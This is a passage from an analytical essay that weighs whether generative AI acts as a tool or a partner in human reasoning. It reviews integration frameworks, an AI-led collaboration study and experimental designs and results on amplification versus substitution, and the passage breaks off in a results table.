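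An analyst who copies every recommendation would therefore appear perfectly coupled to the model, and so would one who always does the opposite. So would an analyst whose model merely repeats what the analyst has already decided, because mutual information is the same in both directions and doesn't show who influenced whom. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. By that measure, the analyst who copies everything scores zero. The two measures thus give opposite results for uncritical delegation, which co-regulation is supposed to prevent. To recognise such delegation, researchers would also need to know what the analyst would have decided without the model and why the analyst accepted or rejected its advice.

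## Tool and partner as a continuum

Software did part of people's reasoning before generative AI existed. A statistics package estimates how strongly two things are related, a theorem prover searches for a proof, and an expert system applies a specialist's rules to a new case. If a language model is a partner because it participates in reasoning, these programs seem to be partners too. The difference between a tool and a partner would then be a matter of degree.

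Ayodele and colleagues raise this objection and agree that the distinction is "better understood as a continuum than a binary", but add that generative AI occupies "a qualitatively different position on this continuum". Slightly earlier they call AI "categorically different" from previous technologies. These statements are compatible if "categorically" doesn't rule out cases in between, just as orange and red look different even though one shades into the other. But anyone who makes such a claim has to say which quality differs.

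Ayodele and colleagues name three qualities of language models: they generate novel inferences, construct arguments that nobody explicitly programmed, and produce outputs that people have to evaluate. Older programs had each of these qualities to some extent. In 1996, William McCune's theorem prover EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The inference was new, and nobody had programmed the proof. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, suggested which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It could also list the rules behind its advice, so doctors could evaluate its reasoning as well as its answer.

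But EQP couldn't advise a doctor and MYCIN couldn't do algebra, while a chatbot can be used for both. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, counts this range of uses as one of the two distinctive features of chatbots. A phone also does many things, but mostly because it runs many applications, whereas a chatbot is a single application. The paper discusses early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and the range has grown since. This range is more likely to be what is new about generative AI than any one of the three qualities, though it too is a matter of degree.

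### Blurred boundaries

Theorem provers could be hard to classify even if the difference between tools and partners is real, just as day differs from night although nobody can say at which second one becomes the other. One could arrange devices and helpers in a long row from an abacus to a human colleague, each only slightly different from its neighbours. If such small steps proved that tools and partners don't really differ, they would also prove that a colleague is no different from an abacus.

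This defends the distinction but doesn't show which side AI is on. We can reasonably say that dusk is neither day nor night, and a language model might similarly be neither tool nor partner.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a related argument about the extended mind in *Minds* (2010). People build many things that support their thinking, and when an outside resource seems to be part of someone's mind, Sterelny sees this as a limiting case of that support. On his view the extended mind thesis isn't false, but the general account of support explains more. A defender of the tool view could similarly say that partners may exist as an extreme kind of tool, but that we learn more by studying how tools vary.

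### Several scales at once

Tools and partners may differ in several independent ways. If so, they don't form a single continuum, unlike day and night, which differ mainly in the amount of light.

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, describes eight ways in which a person and an artifact can be more or less closely integrated:

- information flow: which way information passes, and whether each step depends on the one before;
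- reliability: whether the person can get at the artifact when they need it;
- durability: how long and how often they use it;
- trust: whether they take its information to be true;
- procedural transparency: how little attention it takes to use;
- informational transparency: how easily they understand what it provides;
- individualisation: how far they have adapted it to themselves;
- transformation: how far its use has changed their brain or skills, or the artifact itself.

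Each of these describes a relation between a person and a tool, so the same compass can score high for a sailor and low for someone who bought it yesterday. Information flows one way from a clock, because looking at it doesn't change the time it shows. With a shopping list it flows both ways, since the shopper writes the list and later reads it. Drafting an essay on paper is reciprocal, because the writer uses the outline to think of details, changes the outline in light of them, and repeats the process.

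Heersmink doesn't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for being part of an extended mind, and expects a large grey area. The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that trust and transparency matter most, at least for external memory. Heersmink replies that ranking the dimensions would encourage researchers to overlook the rest.

These scales measure how close something is to being part of a person's own thinking, so Otto's notebook would score high on nearly all of them and a new colleague lower on several. To compare tools with partners, we also need scales for what the thing contributes. An earlier version of Heersmink's framework included one, the distribution of computation between person and artifact. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adds others, including autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction) and generality.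 A system can score high on one and low on another. AlphaGo, for instance, is fairly autonomous but extremely narrow.

The table below draws on both frameworks and uses five scales from 0 to 3:

- Inference: the person works everything out (0); the thing carries out a procedure the person chose (1); it finds its own steps to a result the person specified (2); it also helps work out what result to aim for (3).
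- Independence: it works without the person for almost no time (0), minutes (1), hours (2), or a day or more (3).
- Range: it does one kind of job (0), one family of problems (1), most work with words and numbers (2), or work in the physical world as well (3).
- Exchange: information passes one way (0); the person hands something over and gets something back (1); there are several rounds, each building on the last (2); the two go back and forth in small steps (3).
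- Trust: a careful person accepts nothing it provides without checking (0), a little (1), most of it (2), or nearly all of it (3).

| | Inference | Independence | Range | Exchange | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook used for drafting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Calculator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistics package | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Theorem prover on a hard problem | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
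| Chatbot in conversation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI agent working alone for a day | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human colleague | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The scores are rough judgements about typical use, and several are debatable, but changing a few wouldn't make the columns rank the tools in the same order. The notebook ranks last for inference and joint first for trust, while the chatbot is nearly the reverse. The theorem prover is far more independent than the chatbot. EQP searched for about eight days before it found its proof, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. The AI agent does much more than the calculator but scores the same on exchange, because it takes its instructions in the morning and returns the result in the evening.

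To get one continuum from these scales, we would have to combine them into a total, *S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*₅*s*₅, where each *s* is a score and each *w* is the weight we give that scale. With equal weights, the colleague gets 13, the theorem prover and the AI agent 10 each, and the chatbot 9. If we count inference and range double, the chatbot overtakes the theorem prover by 14 to 13, so their order depends on which scales we think matter more. No positive weights would put the chatbot ahead of the colleague, because the colleague scores at least as high on every scale.

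It isn't clear that trust should count in favour of partnership. Ayodele and colleagues treat a partner both as something like one's own memory and as something whose reasoning people have to evaluate. On the second view, unchecked trust should count against partnership. If we subtract the trust score instead of adding it, the chatbot scores 7 and the theorem prover scores 4.

Still, the table suggests a better version of their claim, which is that generative AI stands out for its combination of properties rather than its position on a single continuum. Both AI systems combine a high score for inference with a wide range, and none of the older devices does. If we instead scored who can answer for a mistake, only the colleague would score above zero, and the AI agent would be level with the notebook.

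### The same system in different uses

Each row in the table describes a typical use, but a chatbot's position on the scales depends on the question. It works like a reference book when an analyst asks for a company's revenue last year, but it is at the top of the inference scale when the analyst asks what a buyer of that company should worry about.

*Human and AI collaboration in Fitness Education* (2025), which followed one Pilates instructor over time, describes movement along this continuum. The instructor sometimes used GPT-4 as a convenient source of ideas and at other times refined a class plan with it over several rounds, almost as if brainstorming with a colleague. A study of one instructor can't show how common this is, but it does show that "tool" and "teammate" can describe the same system.

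A chatbot can shift from tool to partner in only three messages. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, imagines someone who asks a chatbot for help writing a "pattern", meaning a description of a common solution to a recurring problem. The request is so vague that the chatbot might produce a knitting pattern. The person then explains the word, which will probably get them some examples. In the third message, they tell the chatbot to ask them questions until it has enough information. The chatbot then takes the initiative at the person's request, choosing what to ask next and judging when it knows enough.

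Weiss describes four ways of working with AI, depending on how large a task the AI gets and on whether it waits for instructions or acts on its own. In *instruction*, where the AI gets small tasks and acts only when prompted, the person probes it with prompts and learns from its answers. Once they can describe a self-contained task well, they may move to *delegation*. *Assistance* suits work that mixes demanding and routine tasks, and *co-creation* suits tasks that need several perspectives. People can also move in the other direction. Weiss cites Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski, who argue that people have to work closely with AI before they can automate a task, and have to step back in when conditions change and the automated solution fails.

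So it makes more sense to ask whether a system is acting as a partner in a particular piece of work than whether it is a partner in general. When a company buys the same model for two hundred analysts, the model may act as a partner in some of their work and as a tool in the rest.

### When a difference of degree matters

A small change in quantity can have a large effect. If each person with an infection passes it to 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases falls to about 12 new cases after twenty rounds of infection. If each passes it to 1.1 others, it grows to about 670, because an outbreak grows when each case causes more than one new infection on average.

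Weiss may mean something like this when writing that the move from tool to partner is "not a gradual change" but a shift in agency and responsibility. Taken literally, this conflicts with Weiss's own scheme, in which autonomy and initiative both come in degrees. It makes sense if something important changes once they are high enough. Responsibility doesn't seem to change, since the analyst still has to answer for the report.

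Heersmink and colleagues suggest another possible threshold, the point where the machine does most of the computational work. A writer who uses a word processor still composes the text, but a chatbot can write a whole essay from one short instruction. They call this "a new division of computational labour". It is new for writing, but Heersmink made much the same point about arithmetic in an earlier paper. With pen and paper, the person does most of the calculation. An abacus divides it between the person and the beads. With a pocket calculator, the person only enters the problem and the device works it out, so if this is the threshold, calculators crossed it long ago.

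*From Prompts to Context* (2026) classifies uses of generative AI by how closely the person specifies the task, how much initiative the AI takes, and whether it helps shape decisions along the way. A system used as a tool carries out a bounded part of the job, while one used as a partner influences how the problem-solving develops under a person's guidance.

Influence on decisions is the most promising candidate, because it can change the kind of mistake people make. Suppose an analyst asks whether a company can repay its debts and the model miscalculates the cash flow. The analyst can find that mistake by checking the figures. Now suppose the model has persuaded the analyst to ask instead whether the company is growing faster than its competitors. Every figure may be correct, and the analyst may still recommend a company that is about to go bankrupt. Checking the figures won't reveal this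 mistake, because the analyst asked the wrong question.

The threshold would be the point where a system starts to influence which question the person is trying to answer. Beyond it, people need a different skill, which Ayodele and colleagues call critiquing criteria. They point out that a contract can meet every stated requirement and still fail to serve the client's interests. This is a difference in kind by the earlier test for restructuring, which is based on what people must learn and how they fail.

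Software could cross this threshold before generative AI. Perkins noted in 1993 that a pull-down menu leaves the choice to the user but organises the options in advance. Teaching software of the time went further and chose the next problem based on how well the pupil was doing. In both cases, the designers had to work out the possibilities beforehand. A language model can come up with options on almost any subject, even for a company nobody has asked it about before. That makes the threshold much easier to cross, and perhaps makes the crossing harder to notice, since a paragraph of advice doesn't look like a menu.

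### Earlier claims about partners

People were already describing computers as partners in the 1960s, when computers could do far less than they can now. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, traces the "teammates or tools" choice to two computing pioneers of that decade. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a symbiosis in which the computer would be like a colleague whose abilities supplement the user's. Douglas Engelbart wanted to augment the human intellect with systems that people would control. The review presents today's argument about teammates and supertools as an echo of this difference.

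Shaffer and Clinton's *Why all CSL is CL* (2005) makes the most general version of the claim that computers take part in thinking. It argues that all computer-supported learning (CSL) is collaborative learning (CL), even when a pupil is alone with the machine. Writing had let people store memories outside the head. In Shaffer and Clinton's account, computers also let people put a way of thinking outside the head, where it can run without them. They conclude that people "think with rather than using tools".

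One of their examples is the video game *Full Spectrum Warrior*, developed from a US Army training simulation. The virtual soldiers are programmed to move in formation, and the player decides where and when they move. Fighting the battle requires both kinds of knowledge. An analyst who knows the client and a model that can do accounting divide the work in a similar way.

Shaffer and Clinton explain what they mean by taking part with an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A shepherd who builds a fence can read a book instead of watching the sheep. The fence shares in the shepherd's action by keeping the sheep together. Shaffer and Clinton suggest treating people and objects as equivalent participants, and coin the word "toolforthoughts" because they think thoughts and tools can't exist without each other. On this view, a pupil who adds 2 and 2 on a calculator hasn't lost the ability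 to add, since it is still present in the pupil and calculator together. But the pupil misses the chance to do something with the calculator that pencil and paper would not allow.

Shaffer and Clinton offer all this as a thought experiment and say that they don't want to replace existing theories. The argument is too broad to support calling AI a partner. If a fence is a participant, so is everything else a person uses, including a language model, and calling AI a participant no longer distinguishes it from those other things. Perkins had likewise written that a person's surroundings participate in cognition, giving as one example a folder left in front of the door as a reminder to take it to work.

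Shaffer and Clinton also drew a line, between static tools such as writing and dynamic ones such as simulations. Ayodele and colleagues draw theirs between the calculator and generative AI. Both treat the newest technology at the time as the important change. Either could still be right, since technologies do sometimes bring something new, but the pattern is a reason to ask for a stated threshold rather than rely on the impression that this time is different.

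### When the AI is in charge

A scale of who directs the work extends past partnership to cases in which the AI runs the task and calls on the person when needed. Weiss mentions the terms *centaur*, for an arrangement in which the human is in control, and *reverse centaur*, for one in which the AI is.

Tang, Peng and colleagues built a system of the second kind, described in *Human Tool* (2026). It breaks a job into steps and assigns each to the AI or the person. It calls on the person for things like preferences, creative ideas, private information or permission, much as an AI agent calls on a search engine or a calculator. The person first fills in a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and the decisions they want to make themselves, and the AI uses the answers to decide when to call on them. The word "tool" describes how the system coordinates the work, and Tang and colleagues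 say it isn't meant to reduce human authority.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips, such as a three-day trip for four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria on a budget of $3,700, and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks. In one, the AI led and called on them for input. In the other, they led and used the AI like an ordinary chatbot with some extra tools. The researchers varied the order and used GPT-4o for both tasks.

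| | AI leads | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plans: accuracy (%) | 86.7 | 72.7 |
| Stories: score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Stories: win rate with human judges | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Stories: reported mental effort | 70.6 | 87.9 |

People also reported somewhat less effort in planning trips when the AI led, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant said leading the AI brought a "management burden" of writing prompts and checking the results. Another said the system that treated people as tools "felt like a partner".

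These results make it hard to argue that people always do best when they direct the AI. They are weaker evidence that AI leadership caused the improvement. Tang and colleagues say that the systems differed only in whether the AI could call on the person, but the instructions for the AI-led version also told it to guide people step by step, encourage them, challenge their ideas and use a friendly tone. A chatbot with the same manner might have helped people who led the work themselves. The study also had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed. Tang and colleagues report only the significant results in their main comparisons, so the overall pattern may be less consistent than it looks.

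The AI also had only partial control. It chose the next step and decided when to ask, but its instructions required it to get the person's approval at the end. The researchers had set the destination, budget and rules for both versions. Cognitive governance was therefore divided among the person, the AI and the researchers, and the experiment moved only one part of it from the person to the AI.

Handing over that part can be sensible. Perkins describes a museum visitor who learns from experience that the audio guide gives a better tour than wandering around, at least until they know the museum better. The visitor can take off the headphones at any time. Some people in Tang and colleagues' study said they felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints where users can take back control.

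## What evidence would decide the question

After the fact, both views can explain most of what people do with AI, so a test has to start from predictions that could fail. Three hypotheses about why someone does better with AI lead to such predictions. If AI amplifies, people's own thinking gets them further. If it substitutes, they hand in the AI's answers. If it restructures, they work in a different way, and the people who are good at it may not be the ones who were good at the old way.

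Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take a test marked out of 100, first alone and then with an AI system that scores 85 by itself.

| | Alone | Amplification | Substitution | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 48 | 85 | 88 |
| Ben | 60 | 72 | 85 | 75 |
| Cleo | 80 | 96 | 85 | 90 |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take a test alone and then with an AI. Under amplification, the AI multiplies every score by 1.2, so the order stays the same and the gap between Ana and Cleo grows from 40 points to 48. Under substitution, their own ability no longer affects their scores, and anyone who could score 90 alone would do worse with the AI. Under restructuring, Ana overtakes Ben, perhaps because she is better at noticing when the AI has misunderstood a question.

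The restructuring column shows only one possible result, since people could work differently and still finish in the same order. Restructuring is therefore the hardest of the three to refute with scores alone.

Some researchers define amplification by the result. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, require that the person and AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone, and that the person's unaided ability doesn't decline. Their index subtracts the better solo score from the pair's score, then divides the difference by that solo score. Cleo's 96 gives (96 − 85)/85, or about +0.13, while Ana's 48 gives about −0.44, although the AI multiplied both their scores by the same amount. The index is useful to an employer deciding whether to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't show whether anyone's thinking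 changed.

### How scores can mislead

If the AI doubled everyone's score, Ana would get 80, and Ben and Cleo would both get 100, the maximum score. That is amplification, but the scores bunch together as they would under substitution. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) say that a ceiling like this explains part of the levelling in their data, which come from 667 people answering multiple-choice questions.

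Luck can change how people rank on a short test. If Ben has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and Cleo has an 80 per cent chance, Ben will beat Cleo on a three-question test about 15 per cent of the time and tie with her about 30 per cent of the time. Most people in Riedl and Weidmann's data answered only three questions alone, so the researchers draw conclusions about the whole group but not about any one person's rank.

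How much people trust the AI can produce results that look like either amplification or restructuring. If someone copies the AI's answer on a random share *t* of the questions, their expected score is (1 − *t*) times their own score plus *t* times the AI's score of 85. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all copy half the time, they get 62.5, 72.5 and 82.5. Everyone gains and the order stays the same, much as under amplification, though the gaps shrink. If Ana copies everything, Ben a fifth and Cleo half, they get 85, 65 and 82.5, and Ana moves from last to first only because she trusts the AI most.

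Choosing well between two answers can raise scores even more. If Ana's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them is right on 91 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.6 × 0.15). Ana could then reach 88 by picking the better answer most of the time, without reasoning with the AI. Ben could reach 75 and Cleo 90 in the same way.

Questions that the AI gets wrong help to show whether people are copying its answers or reasoning better themselves, because people who copy will lose points on them. Riedl and Weidmann check this by looking separately at questions the AI can't answer alone.

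### One ability or two

Riedl and Weidmann's main test asks whether people who are good at solving problems alone are also the ones who are good at solving them with AI. Their statistical model gives each person a solo ability, *θ*, and a collaborative ability, *κ*. It gives each question a difficulty, *β*, and an adjustment, *γ*, for how much harder or easier the question is with AI. The chance of a right answer is then

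- alone: *f*(*θ* − *β*)
- with AI: *f*(*κ* − *β* − *γ*)

where *f* turns the difference into a probability, which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. They also fit a simpler model with a single ability per person and check which one better predicts answers it hasn't seen.

If a single ability predicted people's answers as well as separate abilities for working alone and working with AI, that would favour amplification. Riedl and Weidmann expect pure amplification to produce a correlation near 1 between the two abilities, and a wider spread with AI than without it. They expect pure automation, which this report calls substitution, to produce a correlation near 0. They found that two abilities predicted better than one, but the correlation between them was 0.34 in the main estimate and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, so the result depends a good deal on how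 precisely researchers measure solo ability.

A separate ability to work with AI isn't proof that people think differently when they use it. That ability might consist of writing clear requests or knowing when to trust the answer. Using a pocket calculator probably takes a separate ability too, since some people who are poor at mental arithmetic are quick and accurate with a calculator.

Another proposed test is meant to distinguish a "truly adaptive partner" from a "generally strong tool". A strong tool should raise people's scores in a regular way that depends on the person and the question, while an adaptive partner should produce surprises, such as one user doing unusually well with it in physics and another in moral reasoning. The test can show whether the benefits are uneven, which is interesting in itself, but the tool and partner views don't clearly disagree about that. A calculator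 would also help people who are bad at arithmetic much more than others on questions that need it, and a good human tutor might help everyone about equally.

### Recording the steps

To find out whether people work differently with AI, researchers have to record how they work. If AI only amplifies thinking, people should take the same steps in the same order, but faster or better. If it substitutes for thinking, most of the steps between the question and the answer should disappear. If it restructures thinking, people should take new steps or change their order, and also make new kinds of mistakes.

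Ru matches different kinds of evidence to different parts of the work. Timestamps and successive versions of a document show who did what and when. Researchers need the person's own statements of the problem, from before and after using the AI, to find out whether it changed how they understand the problem. Neither kind of evidence reveals much about who controls the work. Asking people to think aloud can help, though it may also change how they think. Ru describes how Zhong and Zhu avoided this by recording students' screens and eye movements as they programmed, then playing the recordings back and asking the students what they had been thinking.

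Ru also makes five sets of predictions and says what would count against each.

| Prediction | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI equally often may organise their work differently | Forecasts of later checking, exploring or learning, with and without data on organisation | The data add nothing to the amount of use, the task and the person's ability |
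| Equally good results may come from differently organised work, with different consequences later | Later unaided work by people who did equally well with AI | Researchers find no differences in organisation, or the differences predict nothing |
| People may reorganise their work without using AI more or less | The same people over time, for example after the AI makes a serious mistake | Organisation and amount of use always change together |
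| AI may add ideas and crowd out the person's own in one session | What happens to people's first ideas with and without AI | AI adds ideas, but people's own survive just as often |
| Working one way repeatedly changes what people practise, and may later change what they are good at | Counts of practice, then tests of ability much later | Practice doesn't differ, or it differs and abilities don't |

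The first two predictions are almost impossible to disprove as worded, since a single example shows that something *may* happen. They become easier to disprove only when Ru adds that data on organisation should improve the forecasts. If such data never improved them, knowing how much people use AI and how well they do with it would be enough to make the forecasts, which is roughly what a supporter of amplification would expect.

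A good experiment would have analysts list everything that worries them about a company before half of them consult a model and the rest work alone. Researchers would then count how many of the original worries reach the final report and how many new ones appear. They need the group without AI because people drop some ideas anyway. Suppose the analysts with AI add five worries on average and drop three, while those without it add two and drop one. AI would then have widened the analysis but also displaced some of the analysts' own thinking. Comparing only the finished reports would miss that displacement.

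The fifth could easily become circular. If researchers classify people as "checkers" because they check a lot, they learn nothing by finding that checkers get more practice at checking. Ru therefore wants them to count practice separately from that classification, over many tasks, and to measure abilities separately from both.

Ru also argues that comparing people with AI to people without it isn't always the most informative design. Two groups could instead use the same model for the same length of time. One would write a draft and ask the model to criticise it, while the other would start from the model's draft. Any difference between the groups would come from how they organised the work.

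### Taking the AI away

Researchers can't tell which of the three hypotheses is right from a drop in scores when the AI is taken away. Ana, Ben and Cleo's scores might fall back to 40, 60 and 80 whether the AI had amplified their thinking, replaced it, or restructured it only while they were using it. Researchers can use the test to detect a lasting change in the person, but the problems must be new, or people may just remember the answers. They also need to test people immediately and again later to see what lasts, since tiredness or a short-lived habit can affect the first scores.

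Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, works out such a design for people who use AI to check whether claims are true. Epistemic transfer is the effect of this earlier practice on how well they later judge new claims without the AI, compared with some other activity. After a first test without AI, chance assigns each person to one of four kinds of practice:

- the AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person judges the claim;
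- the AI shows the evidence and asks for a judgement before revealing the same verdict;
- the person checks similar claims without AI;
- the person does something unrelated for the same length of time.

Immediately afterwards, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with the AI available for a random selection of them. The difference between their scores with and without the AI is the *tool-removal cost*. After, say, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges more new claims without AI. The *epistemic transfer effect* is an AI group's average score on this later test minus that of whichever group researchers compare it with.

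In Trattner's invented example, people get 70 per cent right in the delayed test after practising with AI, 70 per cent after practising without it and 60 per cent after doing something unrelated. The tool-removal cost is 20 points. The transfer effect is 0 compared with ordinary practice and +10 points compared with no practice. Trattner calls the first result "verification on loan", because the AI helps while it is there but leaves people no better than ordinary practice would have. The second comparison shows that they still learned something. Researchers who used only one comparison group could accurately report either that AI taught people nothing extra or that it taught them a lot, depending on which group they chose.

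Trattner also insists that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To call two groups equivalent, researchers must decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the real difference is very probably smaller than that.

A study that Trattner discusses shows how easily such a design can go wrong. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to three kinds of practice. In the immediate test, people in the AI groups always had help with the first four claims and never with the last four. They may have done worse on the last four because the AI was gone or because they were tired. The study also had no group that went without practice, so it couldn't show whether anyone had learned or lost anything overall.

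### Comparing AI with older tools and human helpers

The tests so far mostly measure whether AI changes how people think, and tools such as writing can do that too. To determine where AI falls between tool and partner, researchers need to compare it with something everyone accepts as a tool and someone everyone accepts as a partner.

Many experiments compare students who use AI with students who get less help or none. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT from a 2025 review by Deng and colleagues. Only 11 clearly gave both groups the same general kind of teaching, such as feedback from ChatGPT for one and from a teacher for the other. Only 6 also matched the groups on study time and on practice for the final test. Another 33 described the teaching too vaguely to tell whether it was the same. In 7, the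 ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. One of these had one group translate a text with ChatGPT and the other translate it by hand, and counted the result as a measure of learning.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already criticised this research for unclear treatments and mismatched comparison groups. The complaint goes back to the education researcher Richard Clark, who argued in 1983 that when pupils seem to learn more from a new medium, the cause is often a better teaching method that came with it. If students with ChatGPT get feedback and the others don't, the feedback alone may explain the difference in results.

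Studies that compare AI with an older tool usually choose a search engine. Kosmyna, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. Stadler and colleagues compared AI with ordinary web search in 2024, in one of the 6 well-matched comparisons. If people using a search engine reorganise their work in the same ways as people using a language model, AI is continuing something that older tools began. If only the AI users reorganise their work this way, AI has brought something new, though a new tool could do that too.

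A stricter comparison would give one group a conversation with a model and another the same information on a fixed page. If both groups made the same mistakes and learned the same things, the model's ability to respond would matter little. Riedl and Weidmann approximate this comparison by applying their method to older data in which people received AI advice but couldn't reply to it, but those data come from different people doing different tasks with a different kind of AI.

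Comparing AI with a human helper would give the most direct evidence on whether it acts as a partner. People using AI should behave like people with a search engine if the tool view is right, and more like people with a colleague if the partner view is right. Researchers could look at what people question, how they divide the work, which errors they miss and what they can do alone afterwards. They could also leave the same fact, such as a lawsuit, out of the colleague's advice and the model's, and see who notices.

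ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing* describes a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues that has nearly all the groups needed to decide the question. University students revised essays with a ChatGPT bot, a human writing expert over live chat, a checklist or no support. But the bot and the expert presumably gave different advice at different speeds, and students may treat an expert differently because they know they are talking to a person.

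Studies can hide whether a helper is a person or an AI, so that knowing which it is doesn't affect how people respond. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 224 students worked in groups of three and believed that both their teammates were students. This was true in 30 groups, but in another 67, one teammate was an AI system that was either agreeable or argumentative.

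Other studies come close to the right comparison without making it. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly gave people a human or an AI partner and didn't reveal which until afterwards, but the paper leaves out the human pairs. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) investigates what a human partner adds, but everyone in it has AI, so it can't compare human pairs with human-AI pairs. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, some of whom learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" while others had ordinary software training. This tests a way of presenting AI, and its effect is hard to isolate because the first group had also followed a different procedure for working in pairs.

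Equal test scores would not be enough to show that a chatbot is a thinking partner. In 2015, the international PISA tests measured how well 15-year-olds solve problems together by pairing them with scripted computer agents instead of people, so that every pupil got the same treatment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) reports that one study found no significant difference in problem-solving scores between agents and human partners, and another found comparable scores with both. Few people would say that a 2015 script took part in anybody's reasoning. So if pupils score the same with a chatbot as with a classmate, that shows only that the chatbot can replace the classmate on that test. To show more, researchers would have to find that the chatbot also changes pupils' reasoning the way a classmate does and a script doesn't.

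### What experiments can't settle

These tests can't show whether an AI system is literally part of someone's mind. They can show whether a person meets the conditions a theory sets, such as whether an analyst accepts the model's figures automatically, but not whether those are the right conditions. Philosophers can agree about everything Otto does and still disagree about whether his past acceptance of his notes matters, so observing him for longer wouldn't settle their disagreement.

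Researchers can test whether treating the person and the AI as one system, as Gutoreva and colleagues recommend, gives better predictions. But good predictions wouldn't prove that the AI is literally part of the person's mind. An engineer may predict stopping distances best by treating a driver and a car as one system, without concluding that the brakes are part of the driver's mind.

Experiments also can't tell people which abilities they ought to keep. Trattner accepts that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic, and that it may be reasonable to automate skills nobody needs to retain. A delayed test might show that analysts who rely on AI can no longer work through a set of accounts by hand. Their employer might not mind, but a client who wants somebody able to catch the model's mistakes might object strongly.

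## How people think while using AI

Riedl and Weidmann asked whether people who reason well alone also reason well with AI. They used answers that Chang and colleagues had collected for ChatBench, a set of 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each of the 667 participants first answered a few questions alone. They then answered more, for ten cents per right answer, while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the ones people use now.

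People working alone got 55.5 per cent of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and Llama alone got 39 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, after adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average and Llama by 16. People therefore gained even from Llama, which did worse than they did alone. People working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone, which is unusual. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

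Everyone had worked alone first, but this practice doesn't seem to have contributed to the gain. Some participants answered two sets of questions alone before they got the AI, and they did slightly worse on the second, probably because they were tired.

### Copying, choosing and working together

AI helped people even on questions it couldn't answer alone, where copying shouldn't help, though it helped less than on questions it could answer. If someone has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question right alone, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that using AI raises that chance to about 80 per cent when the model can solve the question by itself, and to about 69 per cent when it can't.

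"Can't" is a little too strong, because Riedl and Weidmann put a question in this group if the model, tested alone, got it right less than half the time. A model that is right four times out of ten will sometimes give the right answer in a conversation, and the person can then copy it. The gain on these questions is therefore weaker evidence against copying than it seems.

Another check used participants who had to give a provisional answer before they could chat with the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Riedl and Weidmann added the rate at which people kept their own right answers to the rate at which they switched to the AI's right answers. If people switched equally often regardless of who was right, the total would be 100 per cent. For example, someone who switched 70 per cent of the time would keep 30 per cent of their own right answers and adopt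 70 per cent of the AI's. The actual total was 147 per cent, so people could tell, to some extent, which answer was better.

Choosing the better of two answers is useful, but a person and an AI can do it without reasoning together. The best evidence of joint reasoning comes from questions that each would probably get wrong alone. On these, pairs scored 4.6 points more than they would have by deferring to the more accurate of the two. People with strong collaborative skills scored about 7 points more than they would have by choosing the right answer whenever either side had it. But the plausible range for that 7-point gain is 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the true benefit could be tiny.

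The weakest solvers gained the most from AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI reduced the variance between people by about 59 per cent. Variance squares each person's distance from the average, so this figure makes the change look larger than it was. The standard deviation fell by about 35 per cent, partly because the strongest people had little room to improve. Still, if AI purely amplified ability, the spread should have widened. Instead, an advantage in solo ability made a bit less than half as much difference once people had AI.

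These results are evidence against both pure amplification and pure substitution. AI seems to have replaced some of the abilities that only strong solvers had, but people could still add something of their own.

### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their approach to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The 1,621 participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Of the participants, 283 worked alone. The other 1,338 first saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but couldn't reply to the system.

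| Correct answers (%) | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7 | 81.5 | 58.2 |
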